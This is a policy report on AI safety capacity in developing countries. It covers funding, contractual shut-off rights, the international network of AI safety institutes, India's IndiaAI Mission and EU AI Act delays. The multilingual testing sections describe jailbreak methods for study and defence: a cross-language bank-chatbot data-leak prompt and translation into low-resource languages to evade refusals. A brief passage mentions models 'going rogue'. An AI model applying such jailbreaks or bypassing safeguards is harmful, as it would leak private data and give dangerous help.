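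The fund was still a proposal in Bridgetown, and neither allAfrica nor Xinhua reports any pledges to it at the summit. The advisory body wanted an independent governance structure that could accept money and in-kind contributions such as computing time from governments and companies. Some of the help could reach countries through a network of AI training and research institutions. dig.watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* reports that 14 countries had nominated institutions for such a network by the New Delhi summit. They included China, India, Kenya and, from the Caribbean, Trinidad and Tobago.

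The advisory body listed testing tools and safety solutions among the things to finance, alongside compute and data, but it did not reserve a share for safety. In New Delhi, Guterres spoke of skills, data, affordable computing power and a supportive local environment. A fund along these lines could pay for safety work, but its managers would be free to spend almost everything on compute, which is easier to count and to show to donors.

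A small reserved share of the fund would pay for several years of testing in each country. Divided equally among about 130 developing countries, $3 billion would give each around $23 million. That would not buy a frontier data centre, but a tenth of it, $2.3 million, would employ ten testers at $50,000 a year for more than four years. The money would probably do more good if the fund gave larger sums to countries with the fewest specialists and let neighbours share a team.

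The proposed fund's reliance on voluntary contributions is a weakness. Many IAEA members pay nothing into the agency's Technical Cooperation Fund, even though its target is much smaller. If the proposed fund's income is unreliable, a country could hire testers one year and lose them the next. A company that donates computing time may also expect recipients to build on its products, so the fund's managers would need to be free to refuse gifts with such conditions.

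### A buyer's right to shut off AI

In a public conversation with Guterres, Mottley demanded a right to shut off purchased AI. She also agreed that a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked a bank in Barbados, according to allAfrica.

For a model that runs on the supplier's servers, an effective shut-off would require several steps:

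1. An official with clear legal authority orders the shut-off and tells the supplier.
2. Government technicians cancel the digital keys that let local software use the model, and the supplier blocks further requests from those accounts.
3. They also cancel the agents' passwords for other systems, such as email and payments, and stop any scheduled tasks that the agents have set up.
4. Hospitals and offices switch to another model, older software or paper records.
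5. The supplier keeps the activity logs so that investigators can find the cause.

The fourth step is probably the hardest. A government that has let its old tax system decay may be unable to switch off the new one, even if it is legally free to. It needs a list of every public service that depends on the model, including those that use software not advertised as containing it, and regular drills to test the backup.

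The contract would have to say who can give the order, how quickly the supplier must obey and whether the government must prove an emergency first. If the government had to prove an emergency, the right might be useless in the first hours of an attack. The contract should also stop payments during the shut-off, apply to resellers and subcontractors, return the government's data in a usable form and say which court would settle a dispute. A supplier could reasonably ask for compensation if a government used the clause just to escape an expensive deal.

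A government's contract covers only what the government buys. To reach private banks, hospitals and consumers, Barbados would need a law that makes the shut-off clause a condition of doing business there. Barbados could also order internet providers to block a model, but users could bypass the restriction, and a careless block might cut off unrelated services on the same cloud servers. An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can turn it off without asking the supplier, but nobody can recall the copies on other people's computers.

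The bank example shows the main limit of the idea. An agent that attacks from abroad may have no connection to anything Barbados has bought, so cancelling the government's accounts would not stop it. Only the person running the agent, the company hosting it or a government with power over them could stop it. Compensation would also require investigators who could trace the attack to a particular model and a court that the company would obey.

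The United States has more direct power over the developers. After OpenAI models went out of control in July 2026, American lawmakers proposed letting their government quickly shut down AI tools that might threaten the public, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Such an order could protect Barbados from a dangerous model, but it could also cut off a Barbadian hospital's access to AI without warning. A buyer therefore needs a promise of notice and help switching systems, as well as its own right to stop using a system.

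With fewer than 300,000 people, Barbados has little power to demand these terms alone. Several small Eastern Caribbean states have bought medicines together since the 1980s, and the region could buy AI the same way. A joint contract would give suppliers a larger market and let the governments share the cost of lawyers, backup systems and drills.

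## The network of AI safety institutes and testing for the Global South

A right to shut off an AI system is of little use to officials who cannot tell when the system is dangerous. An AI safety institute's job is to find that out. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary on the OECD's website, these government-backed bodies evaluate AI systems, conduct basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and scientists.

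In a typical test, staff give a model hundreds of questions or tasks and record how often it provides dangerous help, such as a working plan for a cyberattack. They also try to get around its safeguards. How much they can learn depends on their access to the model. With "black-box" access they can only send requests and read the answers, while "white-box" access lets them examine the model's internal workings. Most institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers, but the EU's AI Office is also a regulator, so it can demand information from companies and penalise them.

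### A network with one African member

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science through a network of institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) describes this group as largely from the Global North. The network first met in San Francisco that November. In its mission statement, published in ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the network hoped that a common approach to safety would let countries "at all stages of development" share the benefits of AI.

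Kenya joined the network in time for its launch, while Germany and Italy did not become separate members. The network still has the same ten members it launched with: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America or South Asia. India has set up its own institute but is not a member of the network.

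In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, and the UK government announced that it would now be the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK's AI minister said the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress", and the announcement linked trust to adoption, jobs and innovation. Joint testing was already the network's main visible activity, so the new name may overstate the change in its daily work. But a body that only improves measurement has less reason to discuss what governments should do when a model fails a test.

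The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guide, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). Each government funds its own institute and chooses which joint projects to enter, and members and developers don't have to act on the results.

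Before the San Francisco meeting, *Safer together*, an article based on a report by the non-profit The Future Society, compared ways to run the network. A secretariat inside the UN or the OECD could collect contributions in proportion to the size of each economy and help countries without institutes, but it might be slow and pay less attention to frontier risks. A secretariat in one country would be more stable, but the host country's priorities could dominate. The members' choice of Britain is closest to the second option, and it leaves poorer countries without a common fund to help them take part.

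### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first as a "proof-of-concept" for international testing. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the published records of all three exercises to find out which institute did what.

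| Exercise | Subject | Leading institutes | Kenya's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Pilot test of one model | United States, Britain, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with Japan | Annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore, Britain | Wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; translated and annotated in Kiswahili |

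The language exercise gives the clearest evidence of how well safeguards work outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the institutes' five-step test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

1. The institutes chose 699 English prompts from existing collections. They covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. Some prompts were harmless, to see whether the models could tell the difference.
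2. They translated the prompts by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set.
3. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin.
4. A third AI model, acting as a judge, decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An acceptable answer had to be relevant and give no help with the harm in question.
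5. People who knew the language judged the answers too, and their verdict counted when they disagreed with the AI judge.

One jailbreaking prompt had the model act as a bank's chatbot, gave it two customers' records and told it to discuss only the logged-in customer's account. That customer then used a different language from the instructions to ask for the other customer's balance, which a safe model would refuse to disclose.

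### What the institutes found

On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

The differences were much larger for jailbreaking. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreaking prompts. Averages can hide this problem. French, for example, trailed English by only about 1% overall, but by 8 to 10 percentage points on jailbreaking.

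The Kenyan team found that the models often mixed English into their Kiswahili answers, repeated the question or answered a different one. Asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions. Another response refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it. In Kiswahili and several other languages, models also gave warnings but then provided part of the harmful instructions.

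The AI judge often missed that last kind of failure because it treated the warning as a sign of safety. In Japan's detailed count, people found 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of prompts unacceptable, but the judge caught only 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 out of 30. It raised no false alarms in either set, so it can pick out some bad answers, but a regulator could not rely on it to clear a model for use.

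These results need some caution because the institutes ran the test only once for most languages and used few human annotators. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current frontier models. Kiswahili was the only African language tested, and it has far more written material than most others.

### Why safeguards weaken in other languages

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, in which English is far more common than Telugu or Kiswahili. They then train it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, using examples and human feedback that are also mostly in English. Some of this training carries over to other languages because the model learns that sentences with the same meaning are related, but this connection is weaker for languages it has seen less often. The model may therefore understand a dangerous request in one of those languages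 well enough to answer it, but not well enough to recognise that it should refuse.

The problem can go unnoticed because developers test mainly in English too, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, pointed out in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*. Automatic filters have the same weakness if their makers trained them on English examples. A literally translated English test can also miss local slang, laws and names, so a good score may mean only that the model handles translated English well.

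In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into several languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave useful help with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, but with fewer than 1% in English. That model is long out of date, but the experiment shows that rich countries also benefit when someone tests safeguards in languages like Zulu, because attackers anywhere can use a translation tool.

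For a health or farming service, misunderstanding users is probably a more common danger than failing to refuse harmful requests. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). In some local languages, the phrase for "waters have broken" translates literally as "thrown away water", so a chatbot may miss that a pregnant woman needs urgent care. Better refusals would not help her, because her question is harmless. The UN scientific panel has also noted that machines have mistranslated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error that could be deadly in a clinic or on a farm.

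A health ministry could not use the failure rates in the joint test to estimate how many of its patients would get bad advice, because the institutes chose many of the prompts to provoke bad answers. It would need its own test, with patients' real questions and nurses to judge the replies. It could also limit the service to approved advice on a few conditions and send anything that sounds urgent to a person. A farming service could likewise take pesticide doses from a checked table instead of letting the model produce them. Staff would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

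### Kenya's limited control over the tests

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. Apart from the lead institutes, only Kenya and one other institute wrote new tasks for the test of AI agents. Fraud and phishing are serious risks in Kenya, where many people pay by phone. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the exercises. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks on their own platform and scored them by their own methods.

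*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the institutes used two AI judges in the third exercise, partly because of what they had learned from the second. Even so, the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues, and the people best able to notice the judges' errors had the least control over the scoring.

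National income does not fully explain the division of work. As far as the documents show, Canada did not run models in any of the exercises either, and both countries may have preferred to specialise. The cost of chips is not always the main obstacle either. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In one, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to researchers in Barcelona, who did the whole analysis on a single consumer-grade chip. The hospitals had no documented part in the design or analysis. In another, the Ugandan group Sunbird AI studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using about 20 hours of computing time paid for by a foundation grant. Sunbird controlled the design, the computing and the publication.

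All twelve projects relied on temporary resources, so none could be sure of testing the next generation of models. Adan and colleagues recommend that each institute in a joint exercise lead work on at least one type of harm, have direct access to the models and keep the right to reuse the tests. Some of this is already possible for the language exercise, because both models are open-weight and the network published the prompts. Kenya could rent chips and repeat the test now if it had the staff and money, but it would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased frontier model.

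### The Global South's own research network

On 20 February 2026, research and civil society groups launched a separate network at the New Delhi summit. It was announced as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but its founders call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and the International Innovation Corps.

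Urvashi Aneja, who heads Digital Futures Lab, argued that many developing countries are unlikely to have a safety institute soon, and that groups working close to users can find problems that a laboratory would miss. The network began with five projects:

- **Languages:** benchmarks (standard tests) for AI in several languages.
- **Gender:** a classification of harms to women and others, which would support a better database of incidents.
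- **Procurement:** guidelines for governments that buy AI.
- **Evaluation methods:** ways to assess social effects, starting with jobs in the Global South.
- **Health:** tests of whether AI information systems meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

The procurement project could have the most direct effect. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe". A ministry can impose a penalty by refusing to buy a system that fails a test in the local language, even if the country has no AI law. The benchmarks and health tests would give the ministry standards to write into the contract.

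The network's funding is less certain. Digital Watch reports that Microsoft promised infrastructure investment and data sharing, but the site's summary of the launch mentions no budget for the network. A group that tests companies' products would also need clear rules on accepting help from those companies.

By the end of May 2026, the network had asked for independent testing and safety infrastructure suited to local conditions in a submission to the UN Global Dialogue. It had also announced a Global South AI Safety Report, with a first edition planned before the Swiss summit in 2027, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The newsletter reports no findings from the five projects, which were then three months old. Balaraman Ravindran, who leads the Madras centre, warned at the launch that several similar networks were starting at once and should coordinate instead of competing.

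### Regional institutes

Few of Africa's 54 countries could staff a full safety institute. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) proposes a regional institute under the African Union. It would pool scarce experts and build on the union's existing AI strategy and data policy. *Safer together* points to the EU's membership of the international network as a model for other regions. It also suggests that institutes could specialise, although a country that relies on a partner for an important test would be vulnerable if relations between them worsened.

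Southeast Asia has made the most progress. Leaders of ASEAN, the region's main intergovernmental group, adopted a declaration on an AI safety network in October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Digital ministers endorsed it in January 2026 and chose Kuala Lumpur for the secretariat (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). The network's tasks include capacity-building, so it covers both safety and development aims. The US-ASEAN Business Council describes plans for a governing council of senior officials and for cooperation with industry and outside governments. Singapore belongs to both this network and the international network of AI safety institutes, which could help its neighbours use the international tests.

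Africa has a smaller research hub at the University of Cape Town, and the Global Center on AI Governance helps to lead it. Canada's IDRC and the British Foreign Office fund the hub through AI for Development, the aid programme Britain announced alongside the Bletchley Park summit. Aid money therefore now pays for safety research as well as AI labs and language data. The hub aims partly to get African priorities into the global safety debate, but as a university project it has no official power over AI companies.

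Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led campaign group, asked rich countries to start with a six-month study of what prevents developing countries from setting up institutes. In November 2025, a research centre in Delhi launched a report on the options, *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* (LIRNEasia, 2025).

A rough calculation suggests that a regional institute could cover many languages with a reasonable amount of work. Testing two models on 699 prompts produces about 1,400 answers. If two annotators each spent three minutes on every answer, they would work about 140 hours in total per language. The Masakhane African Languages Hub works on 50 languages, so covering them all would take about 7,000 hours, or the work of four people for a year. Translation would add to this, and the institute would have to repeat the test for important new models. Africa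 has more than 2,000 languages, so the institute would have to choose which ones to cover.

An African Union institute could not force a company to hand over a model or withdraw a faulty product, so national regulators would have to act on its results. The simplest arrangement would be for the institute to run the tests and for member states to require a pass in their public contracts.

### Which harms to test for

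Orembo's larger criticism is that safety institutes test for the wrong things, or at least for too few. They concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon, deceive its testers or act without human control, but many of the harms in Africa arise from how institutions use a system. A credit-scoring program may deny informal workers loans because they have no payslips, or an automated welfare system may give people no way to appeal. A model could pass every frontier test and still cause these harms in a country with weak courts and no effective data protection authority.

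One reply is that safety institutes have few experts and should use them for severe risks that nobody else can test. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that some national security evaluations may be open only to government bodies authorized to handle secret information. A university or consumer group can study unfair credit scores but cannot lawfully obtain classified knowledge about weapons to check a model's answers. An institute that tried to cover every harm from AI might test for the most severe risks badly.

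This argument is good for the British institute, which has access to frontier models and government specialists, but much weaker for a small institute in a country with neither. Kenya would gain little by repeating a British test for biological weapons with fewer staff and less information. Its testers can add more by checking whether the safeguards it examines still work in Kiswahili, or whether an AI agent can defraud users of mobile money. Both risks could be severe, and a team in London is poorly placed to assess either.

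Credit scoring and welfare need a different kind of inspection, in which testers examine the data, the officials' decisions and the appeals process as well as the model. A financial regulator or an ombudsman often already has the legal power to do this, so a safety institute could lend it technical staff without taking over the job.

### What a wider network can share

The language exercise produced public prompts, translation guidelines and annotator instructions that any country can use. The network named the two models in its report but did not disclose which results belonged to which. A buyer such as a Kenyan ministry would have good reason to ask, because the gap between the models in Kiswahili reached 31 percentage points in some categories. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate on unreleased models, but it is harder to justify for models that anyone can download and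 test.

Other information is more dangerous to share. A list of questions about making a pathogen, with the correct answers, could help an attacker, and so could a jailbreak that still works. Test results may also contain trade secrets. *AI Safety Institutes* adds that the institutes have different legal powers, so one may be unable to share information that a company was required to disclose to it. Every new member adds staff and computers from which secrets could leak.

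A country can often use the conclusion of a test without seeing the details. Zambia's health regulator, for example, needs to know which version of a model passed, in which languages, with which safeguards switched on, and what changes would invalidate the result. A trusted institute could provide this in one page, leaving out the questions about pathogens, which the regulator does not need.

When a tester finds a new jailbreak, the network could follow the usual practice for software flaws. The tester would tell the developer privately and set a deadline for a fix, warn members whose public services use the model, and publish the details later. For open-weight models, a fix would not reach copies already downloaded, so members might have to keep the method secret for much longer and advise users to add a filter or switch models.

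Institutes also have a reason to keep some ordinary test questions secret, because developers can train a model on public questions and raise its score without making it safer on new ones. A regional institute could keep its own secret questions in Hausa or Amharic and report only the scores. Developers and larger institutes would have a reason to work with it, since they could not easily produce such a test themselves.

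## India and the European Union: safety rules inside programmes to spread AI

A government can build safety into its own programme for spreading AI without waiting for other countries to agree on tests. India and the European Union have both tried this, in nearly opposite ways. India placed a small safety institute without regulatory powers inside a large spending programme. The EU began by passing binding safety duties. The following year it launched programmes to speed up the use of AI, and it then postponed many of the duties before they took effect.

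### What the IndiaAI Mission pays for

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, as the government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024). A division of a state-owned company under the electronics and IT ministry runs it, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission*. Its budget is ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time (a crore is ten million). The government gave this breakdown in a later answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025):

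| Part of the Mission | Main purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheap access to AI chips | 4,563 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built AI models | 1,971 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for new AI companies | 1,943 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Courses, fellowships and teaching labs | 883 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for health, farming and other public needs | 689 | 6.6% |
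| Datasets Platform | Shared data for developers | 200 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | Administration | 103 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Safety research and tools | 20 | 0.2% |

The Mission therefore set aside five times as much for overheads as for safety. The safety allocation is about $2.5 million over five years, while the forerunner of Britain's safety institute started with roughly fifty times as much. India's allocation, 0.2% of the Mission's budget, is the only part reserved for safety, though it doesn't include any testing that developers pay for themselves.

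The compute programme is the largest part of the IndiaAI Mission and the furthest along. The cabinet originally aimed for at least 10,000 AI chips (GPUs), according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The Mission approves private companies as suppliers and subsidises the price that researchers and start-ups pay, rather than building one national data centre. The government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, reports more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar. At that price, the two-week project to adapt a language model to Haitian Creole would cost about a quarter of the $65,000 estimated at commercial rates.

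By July 2026 the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to Ease My Prep's summary of a government release, *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026). That is only about ten days of continuous work for 38,000 chips, so approved use was much smaller than the number of chips suggests. The summary also lists 20 proposals for Indian-built models, including Sarvam AI's language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and a basic AI course that more than 2.6 million people had completed. On 26 November the government launched another set of models, Chariot-1, which IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) credits to a company called Chariot Artificial Intelligence.

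The Mission's spending has fallen far behind the plan. It spent ₹19 crore in the financial year 2024–25, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut that to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spends both amounts in full, it will have used less than 18% of its budget in three of its five years. One likely reason is that, in the compute programme, private suppliers buy the chips and the government pays a subsidy only when somebody uses them.

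### A safety institute spread across universities

The Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) explains that the IndiaAI Mission would incubate the institute on a "hub and spoke model". Universities, research institutions and companies would join a central hub and take on projects from the Safe and Trusted AI part of the Mission.

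The Mission chooses those projects by open competition. The second round, which opened in December 2024, received more than 400 proposals, and a committee selected five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The total is now 13. The Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras are building Saakshya, a system to detect deepfakes, and IIT Kharagpur is working on detecting fake voices during calls. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur is trying to reduce bias in medical AI. Other teams work on privacy, explaining AI decisions, and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.

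Even if the entire safety budget went to these 13 projects, they would get less than $200,000 each on average. The arrangement is cheap because the universities already employ the researchers, and it lets India draw on people who know its many languages. But a professor with a two-year grant to study deepfakes can't easily drop that work to test a new model before its launch next month. Research grants don't provide the permanent staff or the right of access to models that a safety institute needs for regular testing.

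It is also unclear how far the institute exists as an organisation. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work, and the July release stated that the government had set it up. But Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that on 7 October the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said the Mission would add more safety projects once the institute was formally constituted. A week earlier, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued that India still lacked one. These accounts are consistent if the institute is so far mostly a name for the university projects, with its formal structure still to come.

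Its output by late 2026 consisted mainly of research tools under development. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same October event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". His university runs some of the safety projects and would gain from more funding, but his claim is specific and would be easy to disprove if it were wrong. The international network of safety institutes has tested models in Telugu and Hindi.

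According to a summary of India's governance guidelines by the law firm JSA (2025), the institute's tasks are research, risk assessment, safety testing and drafting standards. None of these allows it to block a model, a grant or an allocation of chips. If it found a serious fault in a model like Chariot-1, it could advise the developer and the ministry, who would decide what to do. The guidelines also encourage companies to certify their own systems (JSA, 2025).

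The Mission could give the institute some influence without a new law. It could release subsidised computing time in stages and hold back the last stage until a model passed the institute's tests in its intended languages. A company whose model failed could still rent chips elsewhere, so this would not amount to a ban. The testers would also need protection from the Mission's managers, who have an interest in announcing launches. Otherwise, India would recreate the US Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

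### The ministry that promotes and coordinates

India's electronics and IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. They address both AI development and safety, with recommendations on infrastructure, capacity-building, regulation, risk reduction and accountability. They are not law. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) states that the guidelines prioritise "innovation over restraint" and recommend three institutions: the AI Safety Institute, a committee of experts on technology and policy, and an AI Governance Group to coordinate across government.

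Under the guidelines, the government's principal scientific adviser would chair the Governance Group. On 13 April 2026 the ministry instead announced an AI Governance and Economic Group chaired by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for the Mission and for the New Delhi summit, as Shivangi Nadkarni reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The scientific adviser is an ordinary member, alongside the chief economic adviser, senior officials from other departments and a representative of the national security secretariat. The ministry's top civil servant chairs the expert committee, which includes three industry associations and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras.

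The same minister is therefore in charge of both spreading AI and coordinating the government's response to its risks. This makes it easier to plan the two together, and Vaishnaw has the authority to make other ministries cooperate. It also means that the group that might have to restrain the Mission has a leader who is not independent of it.

The group will study AI's effects on jobs, draw up a ten-year plan and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". This sorting could be the closest thing India has to a way to slow the spread of AI. For example, the group might recommend immediate use of AI to translate government forms, a trial in a few districts for AI that reads X-rays, and a delay for AI that decides who gets welfare payments. But the categories apply to types of use, so a badly made translation tool could still fall under "deploy".

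Nadkarni also points out that the group excludes the regulators for banking, securities, telecoms, competition and data protection. These regulators can already give orders to companies. If an AI system unfairly rejects loan applicants, the Reserve Bank of India can act against the lender, while the new group can only advise. The exclusion separates the people who judge the risks from many of those who could enforce a decision.

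India has binding rules on deepfakes. Since 20 February 2026, online platforms have had to detect and label AI-generated content and restrict harmful material. The ministry then proposed stricter labels that would stay visible throughout a video. Press organisations demanded that it withdraw the draft, which they said endangered press freedom.

Vaishnaw moved towards a wider law during the autumn. On 8 October he promised a consultation paper on AI rules within a month. Safety would be its most important subject, but it would also cover skills and making sure that nobody is left behind, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now justified a law, although months earlier the government had considered a general AI law unnecessary, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026)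 reports. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

### Europe's adoption programmes

The EU first passed a law, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages over the next three years. The European Commission then turned to the concern that European companies were using too little AI. In 2024, only about 13.5% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used it.

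In the AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, the Commission promised at least 13 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It hoped to raise €20 billion for the gigafactories from public and private investors. The plan also covered data, skills and help in complying with the AI Act. The Apply AI strategy, published in October 2025, directed about €1 billion, mostly from existing EU programmes, towards the use of AI in areas such as health care, manufacturing, energy and public administration.

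These programmes were connected to the safety rules from the start. While preparing Apply AI, the Commission asked businesses what made the AI Act hard to follow, and many responded with complaints. The Commission's AI Office both supports AI development in Europe and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

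The Act classifies a system as high-risk if people use it for decisions that can seriously affect someone's safety or rights. High-risk systems include stand-alone systems for purposes such as recruitment, access to education, biometric identification and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery.

Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Once the duties apply, it will have to do the following:

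1. Identify the risks, such as rejecting qualified women because past employees were mostly men, and reduce them.
2. Check that its training and test data are relevant and representative enough, and look for bias.
3. Write technical documentation and make the software keep logs, so that an inspector can reconstruct what happened.
4. Design the software so that a trained person can understand its recommendations and overrule them.
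5. Test it for accuracy, reliability and security.
6. Assess it against the law, sign a declaration of conformity and enter it in an EU database before selling it.
7. Monitor it after the sale and report serious incidents.

An employer that uses the software must keep the logs, tell applicants that AI is used in the decision and assign someone competent to supervise the system. In most of the stand-alone categories the seller carries out the assessment itself, so the EU relies on self-certification too. But a European authority, unlike India's, can demand the documents, order a faulty system off the market and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

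### How the Digital Omnibus moved the dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, or on final deadlines if they were not ready by then. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and adopted them in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

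Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, announced its final approval on 29 June. The new law entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), only six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started.

The main date changes appear in *EU AI Omnibus*, a guide for IT teams, and in SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

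| Duty | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Technical marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| National "sandboxes" for supervised trials | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |

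Delaying the sandboxes does little to increase adoption. In some countries, a small company that is unsure how to comply may have to wait another year for a regulator's help.

The Omnibus also made parts of the Act stricter. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their explicit consent or that produce child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement and companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The wider legal basis relaxes a data protection rule but could make AI safer, because a recruitment company can't easily check whether its software discriminates against an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong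 to that minority.

### Missing standards and the pressure to compete

The Commission mainly argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason, stating that companies should have standards, common specifications and guidelines before the high-risk duties begin.

The argument makes sense because of how European product law works. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not give a number or a way to measure it. European standards bodies fill in such details, and authorities presume that a company following an officially recognised standard complies with the matching part of the law. The Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the committees writing them missed the deadline. Without the standards, a large company can pay lawyers and engineers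 to interpret the Act, but a firm with 20 employees may overspend on compliance, guess wrongly or keep its product off the market.

Critics replied that the Commission was putting competitiveness ahead of protection. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider Omnibus package, which also covered data protection, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but worried that the delay would leave people less protected while AI was changing quickly.

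The sequence of events partly supports the critics. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly ruled this out, although the standards were already late. Four months later it proposed a delay as part of a campaign to cut regulation and make Europe more competitive.

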